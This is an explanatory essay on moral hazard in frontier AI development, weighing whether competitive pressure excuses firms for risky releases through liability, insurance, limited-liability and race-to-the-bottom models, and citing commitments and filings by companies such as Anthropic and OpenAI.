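# Moral hazard in AI development: does competition excuse firms that release risky products?

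## What do the two sides claim, and what is moral hazard?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk, or less care, when someone else will bear part of any resulting loss. The term comes from insurance. In debates over artificial intelligence (AI), it describes companies that collect the revenue from a new model while users, bystanders or the public bear much of any harm it causes. That harm can be ordinary, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice, or enormous, such as help in making a biological weapon. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models of their time, often argue that they cannot be much more careful than their rivals. Critics reject this argument, and some think that accepting it would make the problem worse.

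Two statements from 2026 illustrate the disagreement. In February Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its commitment to stop training a model whose safeguards it could not guarantee. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*. In September David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on technology, took the other side, saying "If you can't control it, then don't do it" in the interview covered by CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

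Neither speaker fits his side perfectly. Sacks also warned that China would race ahead if American companies paused, Asianet Newsable reported. This is Kaplan's argument applied to countries instead of companies. Anthropic, meanwhile, announced in November that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

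### The two arguments

The case against the firm, Side A, runs like this:

- A1. The firm knew, or should have known, that its product could cause a certain kind of harm.
- A2. It was free to delay the product, change it or keep it back, and it chose to release it.
- A3. It gained from the release.
- A4. Anyone who knowingly and freely exposes other people to a risk for gain must answer for the harm that follows.
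- A5. So the firm must answer for the harm.

A1 is a factual claim, and whether it is true will vary from one harm to the next. A3 is less necessary than it looks, since a charity that knowingly served bad food would have to answer for it too. But gain strengthens the complaint, because it seems unfair to keep the profits of a gamble and pass on the losses. A4 is too strong as it stands. A surgeon knowingly exposes patients to risk for a fee, but nobody thinks the surgeon must answer for every death, because the patients agreed to the risk and stood to benefit from it. Side A therefore has to say something about which risks are unreasonable, or about people who never agreed to them.

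Or it can drop the question of reasonableness. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, proposes strict liability for companies whose most powerful systems cause a catastrophe. Under strict liability, a party must pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, and Tsalidis points out that the law already applies this rule to ultrahazardous activities. Under the proposal, a firm would have to pay whatever its reasons for releasing the product.

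The case for the firm, Side B, runs like this:

- B1. Rivals will release comparable products whatever this firm does.
- B2. So restraint by one firm would remove little of the risk.
- B3. Restraint could even add to the risk, because a careful firm would lose ground to careless ones.
- B4. Nobody is to blame for refusing a costly sacrifice that would do little good, or would do harm.
- B5. So the blame belongs to the race, or to those who could regulate it.

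The best statement of this in a company's own words is in the introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which carried out the February change. The company had earlier promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It now describes a collective action problem, in which each party does better by acting one way, yet all do worse when all act that way. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the least protected developers would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The result could be a "less safe" world.

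In the same paragraph, Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", though it thought the situation likely enough to prepare for. So in February 2026, B3 was a forecast by a party with an interest in its being true. Anthropic is not the only company with this worry. Semafor reported that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

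Some support comes from people with less at stake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. This supports a narrower claim than B3, because losing customers hurts the firm but doesn't necessarily make the world less safe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 on a five-point scale of severity, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts put the chance that competition would lead to catastrophe within five years at 16.6% on average, where catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These figures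 are averaged opinions that nobody can check against a record. Both sides can accept them in any case, since critics will argue that if the race is that dangerous, so is the decision to join it.

Much of the rest is compatible too. A firm might know the risk, release the product and profit from it (A1 to A3) while its rivals were ready to do the same (B1 to B3). The two sides conflict over their moral principles, A4 and B4, and over the word "free" in A2, since Side B can argue that a firm under enough competitive pressure has no real choice.

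B5 also has a gap. Only companies and governments can pay damages or change their behaviour, so even if B1 to B4 are all true, the blame does not move to someone else until Side B shows that someone else could have stopped the race and failed to. Even then, the firm would still have obligations. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, accept that the collective action problem is real and largely agree with Anthropic's reasons for the change. But they point out that if strong regulation is the only cure, Anthropic's own logic requires it to campaign for regulation harder than it has.

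### From fire insurance to AI

Insurers began to use the phrase "moral hazard" widely in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, as private and social insurance grew in Europe and the United States. They meant that insured people tend to be less careful, and they often intended "moral" as an accusation. In *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, Parra and Winter (2023) recount, with some caution, a rival etymology that traces the word to the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. He used "moral value" to mean what a sum of money is worth to a particular person, with no ethical meaning.

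A woman owns a house with an old chimney. Without insurance, she pays for the chimney sweep and would bear the whole loss if the house burned down, so she has every reason to weigh the price of the sweep against the risk of fire. With full fire insurance, she still pays the whole price of the sweep, but the insurer would bear the loss. She does nothing wicked and doesn't set fire to the house, but she puts off calling the sweep until next winter.

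The economist Kenneth Arrow brought the idea of moral hazard into economics in 1963, using fire as his example. In *Uncertainty and Medical Care*, he wrote that a fire may be largely beyond the owner's control, but carelessness makes one more likely. Medical insurance has a similar weakness, because the cost of an illness depends partly on which doctor the patient chooses and how freely that doctor prescribes. Arrow still called the welfare case for medical insurance "overwhelming" and treated moral hazard as one of the practical limits on it.

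In 1968 Mark Pauly, another economist, wrote that when insured people seek more care than they would otherwise have bought, this is "a result not of moral perfidy, but of rational economic behavior". Penn LDI, a health economics institute, reproduces the passage. Other policyholders pay for each person's extra treatment, so no single patient has a reason to hold back. Pauly concluded that it may be best to leave some medical expenses uninsured, even for people who dislike risk.

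Bengt Holmström's work in the late 1970s, especially a 1979 paper, helped put the problem in a general form that economists call hidden action, in which one party relies on another's efforts but cannot observe them. An insurer can see that a house burned but not how well the homeowner looked after the chimney, so the contract can set a premium and a schedule of payments but cannot specify her care. She then chooses how careful to be, in her own interest, and the insurer has to design the schedule with that choice in mind. The usual solution is to leave part of the loss with her. Holmström showed, as Parra and Winter explain, that when care changes the chance of a loss but not its size, the best contract has a deductible, meaning she pays the first part of any loss herself.

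In the strict sense, moral hazard occurs when one party passes a risk to another by agreement and then takes less care in ways the other cannot see or prevent. The loose sense covers any arrangement in which one party keeps the gains from a risk and others bear the losses, even without an agreement or concealment.

Writers on AI mostly use the loose sense. Saeri and colleagues describe a form of moral hazard in which the people most exposed to AI risks are often not those best placed to reduce them, which has nothing to do with contracts. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the strict sense for AI companies that buy insurance and then have less reason to be careful. But Trout also applies the term to companies that are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay the full damages a court might order. A company can lose no more than it has, so any harm beyond that falls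 on the victims, whether or not anyone agreed to this.

Economists distinguish moral hazard from an externality, which is a cost that falls on people who are not party to the decision or sale that causes it. For Parra and Winter, the difference is whether the party causing the cost has a contract with the party bearing it. A factory that pollutes a river has no agreement with the city downstream, so the pollution is an externality and not moral hazard. They admit that this boundary is "tenuous", since one could treat law and social norms as a contract among everybody.

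The same AI product can create moral hazard in the strict sense for one person and only in the loose sense for another. A subscriber to an image generator has a contract with the company and cannot see how thoroughly it tested the product, which is close to the textbook case. A woman whose face a stranger puts into a fake intimate picture has no contract with anyone involved. The subscriber can cancel or hold out for better terms, but the woman depends on the law, regulators or the company's own scruples. The loose sense covers both people, so it suits a debate that ranges from bad customer service to mass casualties. But the strict sense comes with a worked-out theory of remedies, such as deductibles and inspections written into a contract, and these do little for people who never signed one.

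### Four senses of "responsible"

Both arguments end with a claim about who is responsible, but "responsible" has at least four meanings. Suppose a landlord's boiler leaks carbon monoxide and a tenant falls ill. The landlord caused the harm in the sense that the boiler was the landlord's, but may not deserve blame if a qualified engineer had passed the boiler a week earlier. The landlord might still owe the tenant compensation. Responsibility can also mean a duty to prevent the next leak, which the landlord could share with the manufacturer and the city's inspectors, even though the inspectors caused nothing.

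"Must answer for the harm" in A5 could mean that a company deserves blame or that it owes compensation, and either can be true without the other. Under the rule Tsalidis wants, a blameless company would still pay. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) discusses strategies that would shield developers from legal liability but still be morally risky, so a company that used them might deserve blame and owe nothing.

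The survey by Saeri and colleagues is easy to misread for the same reason. The experts surveyed judged developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, most responsible for addressing AI risks. But the researchers defined responsibility by asking who can deal with a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen, which is mostly about preventing future harm. The result therefore doesn't establish who was to blame for past harm, as Side A would need, or justify Side B in handing the whole job to governments.

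Side B's argument, as set out above, is about blame. Even if it succeeds completely, it doesn't settle who pays the injured or who must now act.

### Justification and excuse

Either a justification or an excuse can clear someone of blame. If an act is justified, it was not wrong in the circumstances. A hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks the window of an empty cabin to shelter overnight does the right thing, though the hiker should probably pay for the window. If an act is excused, it was still wrong, but the person is less to blame or not to blame at all. A nurse who injects a patient with the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabeled the vial has a full excuse. The patient should not have received the drug, but the nurse had no way to know. A man who shoves a stranger for taunting him about his dead brother has only a partial excuse. He should have walked away, but most people would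 blame him less than someone who shoved a stranger for fun.

Companies rarely make clear whether they are offering a justification or an excuse. B3 is a justification, since it holds that releasing the product was right if holding back would have made the world less safe. Anthropic's policy takes this form. Kaplan's remark to TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training is also a justification. It relies on the replaceability argument, the claim that an act does not matter morally because someone else would have done the same. The complaint that the market left a firm no choice is an excuse, which concedes that the release was wrong. A firm cannot comfortably offer both for one release, any more than the hiker can say that breaking the window was right and also that the cold had driven him out of his mind. To assess the justification, one has to know what rivals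 would have done and with what result, while the excuse depends on how strong the pressure was and whether a decent firm could have withstood it.

Explaining conduct doesn't necessarily excuse it. The University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped explains the turn from caution to racing by saying that incentives sometimes overwhelm moral constraints. That may well be true of the AI industry, but it is also true of most embezzlers, and it doesn't excuse them.

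Accepting competition as an excuse can itself create moral hazard. Blame, like a damages award, is one of the consequences a firm faces for a harmful release. If the public, the courts and the firm's own staff accept the excuse, they shield the firm from some of those consequences, much as an insurer does, and a firm that expects to be excused has less reason to be careful. Outsiders will also find it hard to tell how strong the competitive pressure was, so a firm that could have waited can make the same plea as one that could not. This is a good reason to be wary of granting the excuse as a general rule, but it gives little reason to think the excuse is false in a particular case. Hospitals might become more careful if they punished every nurse who injected the wrong drug, but a nurse who was given a mislabelled vial would still not deserve punishment.

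## Why would a firm take risks that other people pay for?

Suppose a firm worth $10 billion is about to release a new model. The model has a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm, for example by helping someone shut down a large country's banks for weeks. The firm could halve this chance by adding a safeguard that costs $1 billion. These figures are invented for illustration.

Without the safeguard, the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is 1% of $1,000 billion, or $10 billion. With the safeguard, it is $5 billion. The safeguard would therefore save society an expected $5 billion, which is well worth its $1 billion cost.

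The firm's calculation is different, even if the law orders it to pay for everything. It has only $10 billion, so it would go bankrupt long before it paid $1,000 billion. Its expected loss is therefore 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, without the safeguard and $50 million with it. The safeguard costs $1 billion and reduces the firm's expected loss by only $50 million, so if the firm's managers care only about money, they will release the model without it.

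A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. This is the judgment-proof problem, and the standard analysis comes from the legal economist Steven Shavell. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) pointed out that an injurer with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. In his model, care costs *x*, and an accident causes a loss *L* with probability *p(x)*, which falls as care rises. The efficient level of care minimises *x + p(x)L*. But if the injurer's assets *y* are smaller than *L*, it can lose only *y* in an accident. A risk-neutral injurer who is liable for any harm it causes therefore minimises *x + p(x)y* and takes too little care. Shavell proved that below a certain level of assets the injurer takes no care at all, and that above it care rises with assets.

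He found a second distortion, in the decision whether to carry on the activity at all. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it counts only the first $100 million of damage. In the AI example, the firm would release the model for any profit above $0.1 billion, although the expected harm is $10 billion.

The problem is milder if the firm has to pay only when it was negligent, meaning that it took less care than the law requires. If a court would treat the missing safeguard as negligence, buying it removes all of the firm's expected liability, compared with half under strict liability. The $10 billion firm still wouldn't buy it, because it would be spending $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $0.1 billion. Economists disagree about how far Shavell's ranking of the two rules holds. *On the Judgment Proof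 Problem*, a later analysis, reverses it for care that requires money rather than only effort.

Some injurers who cannot pay for all the harm they cause may even be too careful. Victims can no longer collect money that a firm has spent on precautions, so a firm close to ruin buys its precautions partly at their expense. According to *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, this can happen only with precautions that make an accident less likely, not with those that only make it smaller. In the example, a 0.5% chance of ruin lowers the firm's effective cost of a $1 billion safeguard by only about $5 million.

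### How much does the firm's size matter?

A larger firm has more to lose, which changes the result of the calculation. The table varies only the size of the firm in the example, under strict liability.

| Firm's worth | Expected saving to the firm | Expected saving to society | Does the firm buy the $1 billion safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.05 billion | $5 billion | No |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | No |
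| $200 billion | $1 billion | $5 billion | Could go either way |
| $500 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| $1,000 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | Yes |

The firm worth $500 billion buys this safeguard, but it would refuse an equally effective one that cost $4 billion, even though society would want it. This gap between the firm's interest and society's closes only when the firm is worth $1,000 billion. It reopens if the possible harm is ten times larger, because it depends on the ratio of the firm's worth to the harm.

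At least one frontier AI company has reached the bottom row. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion on the shares outstanding at the price it set for its shares in November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its owners would bear nearly all of a $1,000 billion loss, so the judgment-proof problem gives them little reason to skimp on care against harms of that size or smaller.

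Victims are in a worse position than this suggests, because most of a young company's market value reflects expected profits, which a catastrophe could wipe out. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and The Tech Portal put the proceeds of the share sale and a private placement at $107.3 billion. Together, these would cover less than a quarter of a $1,000 billion harm even if no other creditor made a claim, and Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases. Its size therefore does more to deter carelessness than to compensate victims.

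*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes the start-ups already selling AI legal help, often with little money behind them, as a classic judgment-proof problem. A wrongly drafted will or a missed deadline in an eviction case can cost one customer a house, and a young company with thousands of customers could not pay for many such mistakes.

### Who else ends up with the bill?

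The $10 billion ceiling in the example depends on limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they put into a company but don't have to pay its debts. If a baker who never set up a company poisons a wedding party, a court can take her savings as well as her shop. The AI firm's shareholders may own another $500 billion, but the victims normally can't claim it. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. Either could lose its whole stake, but as a shareholder it would not ordinarily owe more.

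Limited liability has a good purpose, since few people would buy shares in a company they don't run if they could lose their homes. It also makes bad gambles attractive to shareholders. Suppose the $10 billion firm can take a bet with an even chance of gaining $12 billion or losing $15 billion. The bet loses $1.5 billion on average. But the shareholders can lose only $10 billion, so they gain $1 billion on average, and other people bear the remaining $5 billion if the bet fails.

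Insurance could fix this or make it worse. Suppose the law required the firm to insure the entire $1,000 billion, and the insurer could see whether the safeguard was in place. A fair premium would be $10 billion without the safeguard and $5 billion with it, so the firm would spend $1 billion on the safeguard to save $5 billion. The release would still cost $6 billion, so the firm would drop the plan unless the model earned more than that. Shavell regarded this as a merit of insurance, because the firm would carry out the activity only when it was worth its full cost.

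If the insurer cannot see whether the firm has the safeguard, it charges the same premium either way, and a fully insured firm has no financial reason to pay for precautions. This is the original meaning of moral hazard. Left to itself, the firm would not buy the insurance, because 99% of the premium would cover losses that it could otherwise leave to the victims.

The largest AI companies have very little insurance against catastrophe. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, or 0.03% of the harm in the example, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower (Dey, 2025, for Reuters). According to the same report, OpenAI was considering self-insurance, which means setting aside its own investors' money, and Anthropic was using some of its own funds towards a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Neither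 practice transfers the risk to an outside insurer. A year later, the head of a specialist insurer said in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that the biggest companies would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

Anthropic has told investors much the same. In the securities filing it made in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, it warned that people could sue it over harm caused by its models and that it might not be able to get adequate insurance. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes its warning that after a catastrophe even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity or expertise to provide enough cover. Companies write such sections partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so they tend to list everything that could go wrong. Still, the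 warning supports an important step in the critics' argument, because it shows Anthropic knows there might not be enough money to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

Insurers, meanwhile, have become less willing to cover businesses that use AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wordings, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* describes a much broader exclusion from Berkley, which covers any claim attributable to the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". Rosanes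 (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 records of generative-AI exclusions in force by August. It is too early to say how many businesses have lost their cover. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, quotes a lawyer who expected this to become clear only as policies came up for renewal.

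These exclusions could make firms more careful or less careful. The National Law Review article describes a hypothetical case in which an AI notetaker invents a critical detail in a patient's record, the doctor misses it, and the patient dies. A hospital without cover would have to pay the family itself, so it has a strong reason to ask hard questions before buying the notetaker, which puts pressure on the developer. But if the hospital is too poor to pay, the family bears the loss, and nobody with money at stake is checking the product. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that firms already care too little about catastrophes that would bankrupt them, so the benefit of an insurer's inspections could outweigh the caution firms lose by being insured. He doubts that this would happen without government intervention.

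The developer can also pass its legal costs on to its customers. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a provider that is liable for accidents may charge higher fees to the firms that build on its AI system. This need not cause moral hazard, because victims still get paid and a provider with fewer accidents can charge less than its rivals.

Taxpayers are another possible insurer. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could help finance the company's spending on computing. Soon afterwards she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one for its infrastructure commitments. She had been talking about loans. A loan guarantee protects lenders if a company fails to repay, so it would make borrowing cheaper and give lenders less reason to ask questions, but it would not pay for harm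 done by a model. Her remark is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI took risks with its products because it hoped for a rescue. More relevantly, by October 2026 some industry officials were calling for a government backstop for liability itself, according to Hindustan Times.

Nuclear power provides a precedent for this. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American law caps the industry's liability for radiological accidents at the most insurance it can obtain, and Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, observe that the cap does not limit the harm itself. Trout calls the effect of an expected bailout "charity hazard". Suppose the owners of the firm in the example see an even chance that the government would save their investment. The safeguard is then worth half as much to them, and the firm would have to be worth $400 billion, not $200 billion, before it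 bought the safeguard. If the government instead kept the data centres running but let the shareholders lose everything, their reasons for care would be unchanged.

All of this would matter less if customers, insurers and regulators could see how careful a firm had been and reward it accordingly, but they mostly can't. Kierans and colleagues describe developers' safety practices and testing as highly opaque, with the checking left largely to the companies or to evaluators they hire.

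Results reveal little either. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the firm did or didn't buy the safeguard. A release without a catastrophe would tell the observer almost nothing, because that happens 99% of the time without the safeguard and 99.5% of the time with it. If the catastrophe does happen, the observer should think carelessness twice as likely as care, which still leaves one chance in three that the firm had paid for the safeguard. A firm that expects this has a reason to spend on safety measures that observers can see. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a research memo, raises the concern that insured developers would move towards safety controls that are easy to display but have less to do with the real hazards.

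A company can also avoid paying for harm when each victim loses only a little. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 people bad tax advice that costs each of them $300. The total is $30 million, which any frontier company could pay. But hardly anyone sues over $300, and if one victim in a hundred does, the company pays $300,000. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, compare this reluctance to sue with an injurer's inability to pay. AI legal services make the problem worse, since they often limit their liability in their terms of service, and customers who use a chatbot because they lack legal knowledge would need that knowledge to sue.

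So a rich AI company has the strongest financial reasons to be careful about mid-sized harms, which are large enough for someone to sue over and small enough for the company to pay for. The copyright settlement was in this range. So was a case mentioned in EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026), in which a Florida jury returned a verdict of more than $240 million against Tesla in 2025 over a fatal crash involving its driver-assistance software.

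### Is this really moral hazard?

An economist might object that most of this is an externality, not moral hazard. The people who lose their savings when the banks shut down never had a contract with the firm, and the firm didn't become careless after somebody agreed to cover its losses.

The complaint is right about the terminology, but the firm's reasoning is the same under either name. The firm compares $1 billion with $50 million whether or not the people bearing the other $990 billion signed anything.

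The two ideas are also close here because the public in effect insures the firm against the last $990 billion of loss. Through its laws on companies and bankruptcy, the public has agreed in advance that shareholders will not have to pay more than the firm owns. It provides this cover without charging the firm or inspecting it, although a fair premium would be 1% of $990 billion, or $9.9 billion, which is nearly everything the firm is worth.

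Securities law has a similar gap. It requires companies to describe risks to the people who buy their shares, and was never meant to protect anyone else. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing includes little about risks to the rest of the public, and calls for a second kind of prospectus. It would be unfair to blame Anthropic, which followed the filing requirements. But as a result, the most detailed document a company publishes about its risks is written for investors, who chose to take those risks.

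### Don't the people in charge suffer too?

Executives have more to lose than the owner of a well-insured house. An AI catastrophe could harm them and their children along with everyone else, and after a scandal they may lose their jobs, shares and reputations. On this view, they already have plenty of reason to be careful, and the $50 million in the example leaves out most of these possible losses.

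A company with a lot to lose from a scandal will often take more care than a court would have required. But its rivals may lose business too. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier company could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. If so, a careless firm shares the cost of its scandal with its rivals. Trout compares this to Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. If one firm's accident would cost the industry $100 billion in lost business, and the firm has a fifth of the market, it will count only about $20 billion of that when it decides how careful to be.

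The objection is weaker for catastrophes. Suppose a release would make an executive a billion dollars richer and add a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies. Some people would take that bet with their own lives, and some mountaineers take worse odds for no money. But the release would also put about eight billion other people at risk, most of whom would gain very little from it, and the expected number of deaths is eight million. Fear of dying does restrain the executive, but it reflects the risk to only one life, and it is weaker still if the executive sincerely believes that the risk is smaller than critics think.

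Financial markets can't correct the incentive to take these risks. In his commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that if Anthropic's technology kills everyone, its shares and its bonds will perform identically. An investor who wants to make money therefore has no reason to pay less for the shares because of that possibility, however likely it is.

### Does accepting the excuse make things worse?

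Once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a firm, the threat of higher damages no longer deters it. But the people who chose to release the product can still be disgraced, and they know this beforehand, so blame is one of the few penalties left. A firm that says its rivals forced it to release the product is asking for that penalty to be reduced too.

Suppose a company is about to launch a companion chatbot for teenagers. Finishing the tests on how it responds to talk of suicide would take two months and cost $300 million in customers lost to a rival. Launching without the tests carries a 20% chance of a death that people would blame on the company, which would cost it $2 billion from lost sales, departing staff and hostile regulators. The expected cost of blame is $400 million, so the company waits. Now suppose the public comes to accept competition as a partial excuse and blames companies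 half as much. The expected cost falls to $200 million, so the company launches, and if a teenager dies, it can truthfully say that waiting would have cost it $300 million.

The rival can make the same excuse, and each launch by one company strengthens the other's. Nearly every firm in a competitive market can make it, including the leader, which can point to the firm in second place.

Firms also have some control over how much pressure they are under. A courier who chooses to promise thirty deliveries an hour will have to speed. Similarly, an AI company may tell investors that it will be first, or sign contracts for computing power that only rapid sales can pay for. Anthropic has $895 billion in commitments, of which $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months. There are ordinary business reasons for such contracts, and nothing suggests that Anthropic signed them to have an excuse, but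 they make delay more expensive. The strongest version of the moral-hazard argument is that if pressure from rivals reduces blame, every firm has a reason to cite that pressure and less reason to avoid commitments that add to it.

A company can also give up the excuse of competition in advance. On the day Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If Anthropic later blames competition for a risky release, critics can quote that promise. But it probably won't restrain the company much, since Anthropic withdrew an earlier safety commitment in February.

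One weak point in the argument is that it assumes blame affects what companies do. If customers and staff forget a scandal within a month, whether we excuse the company makes little difference to the public.

The other problem is more serious, and it applies to firms as it did to the nurse with the mislabelled vial. Whether a firm deserves blame depends on what it knew, what it could have done and how much harm waiting would have done. It does not depend on what effect forgiving the firm would have on other firms next year.

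The moral-hazard argument is best understood as an argument about rules. It gives courts, regulators and the public a good reason to make the firm prove its excuse with documents from before the release, rather than later recollections, and to make it compensate victims whether or not the excuse is true. These rules will sometimes be unfair to a firm that had no choice but can't prove it. That unfairness matters less than it would for a person facing prison, though it would still harm the firm's staff and shareholders.

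Only the part about self-made pressure bears on whether the excuse is true. A company that knowingly took on obligations that would force it to rush did have a choice, which it made when it signed. That criticism doesn't depend on incentives, but it doesn't apply to a firm that borrowed modestly, promised little and was still a month from closing because of a rival's release.

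## Does competition make firms take more risk?

The $10 billion firm in the earlier example would skip its safeguard even if it had no rivals, because other people would bear most of the harm. A simple game shows how competition can give a firm a separate reason to be careless.

Two companies are each about to release a new model. Each can be careful and finish its safety tests, or be fast and skip them. The table shows invented profits for each combination of choices, in billions of dollars, with the first company's profit listed first.

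| | Second company is careful | Second company is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **First company is careful** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **First company is fast** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the first company expects the second to be careful, it can earn 6 by being careful too or 8 by being fast. If it expects the second to be fast, it can earn 1 by being careful or 3 by being fast. Either way it earns more by being fast, and the same is true for the second company. So both go fast and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 6 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is the simplest form of the collective action problem that Anthropic describes in its policy. The table leaves out the harm to users and bystanders when the companies skip their tests.

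Now suppose a regulator fines any company that goes fast 3. Going fast against a careful rival now earns 5, less than the 6 from being careful. Going fast against a fast rival earns nothing, less than the 1 from being careful. So both companies are careful, and each earns 6 and pays no fine. Any fine above 2 would work, and so would a premium of more than 2 that customers paid to careful companies. The companies are as greedy as before and still compete, but being careful is now more profitable.

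The fine has to apply to both companies. If only the first faces it, the first becomes careful and earns 1, while the second stays fast and earns 8. A company can therefore be right that being careful alone would be expensive and still have good reason to want a rule that applies to every company.

### Why would carelessness pay?

The game assumes that a fast company beats a careful one. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, examined when this is likely to be true. They point out that companies in most industries have good reasons to make safe products, because buyers pay less for a product they know to be dangerous, injured people sue, and regulators can punish a company or keep its product off the market.

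They expected all of these to work less well for AI. Outsiders can rarely tell how safe a model is, and many of the victims are not customers. Even the company that built the model may be unable to measure its dangers. A company that dislikes one country's rules can also move to another.

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, lawsuits and customers already make the companies bear more of the cost of their failures. These pressures play the same role as the fine in the game. Askell and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it does count against the idea that competition makes carelessness inevitable.

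Being first to market may not be worth much. A company that enters later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars think late entrants often do better. If that were true of AI, companies would have much less reason to hurry.

### How dangerous can a race become?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its skill minus its safety, finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI gets built.

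In the model, a team that cuts its safety level a little is more likely to win. How much it cares about this depends on its enmity, *e*. At 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The cut also raises the chance of disaster if the team wins, but with *n* equally matched teams, each wins only one time in *n*.

Suppose no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A small cut ε in safety raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, where μ is large if skill matters much more than skimping on safety. Winning rather than losing is worth *se*, and the cut adds ε/*n* to the expected risk of disaster. The team stops cutting when the expected gain equals the added risk, which gives *s = μ/(en)*, or full safety if this exceeds 1.

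When μ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If the teams mind losing only half as much, they take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. In the first case, the chance of disaster rises to 67% if each team learns its own skill, or everybody's, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

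This model's weak point is its assumption about enmity. An AI executive may dread losing, but it's hard to believe that many think a rival's safe and successful product would be as bad as a catastrophe. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) shows that a race can be very dangerous without that assumption.

In Polborn's model, each firm decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Loosening the restrictions makes the product stronger, but past some unknown point it causes a catastrophe for everyone. Whether this happens depends only on the firm with the loosest restrictions, so a firm that is more careful than its rivals loses business without making anyone safer. All firms therefore end up with equally loose restrictions.

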